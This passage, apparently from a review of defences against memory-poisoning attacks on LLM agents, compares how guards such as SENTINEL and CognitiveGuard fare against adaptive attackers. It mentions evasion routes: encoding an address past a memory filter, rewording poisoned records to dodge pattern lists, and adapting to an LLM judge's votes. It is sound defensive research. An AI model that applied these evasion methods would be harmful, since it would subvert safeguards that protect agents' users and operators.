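Most of these results come from attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. AM-Sentry's developers acknowledge that an informed attacker might get around both its checklist and its retrieval screen. Leong used one fixed attack throughout and warns that an attacker could encode an address to get it past the filter on recalled memories. The trust-score and Focus Score experiments also didn't include an attacker who adapted to those defences.

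SENTINEL was tested against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded FARMA's records to avoid them. The Reasoning Guard reportedly gave no significant protection in that test. Its list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's own templates, so FARMA's 0% success rate on the hospital agent mainly shows that the guard detects the attack it was designed for.

Qian ran the most detailed tests of this kind. Attackers who adapted to one part of CognitiveGuard succeeded 11.8% to 14.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the standard attack. Combining the adaptations raised this to 18.4%, and an attacker who also accounted for the LLM judge's repeated votes reached 24.7%. That last rate is 70% lower than the standard attack's success rate with no defence, whereas CognitiveGuard reduces the standard attack's success by 90%.
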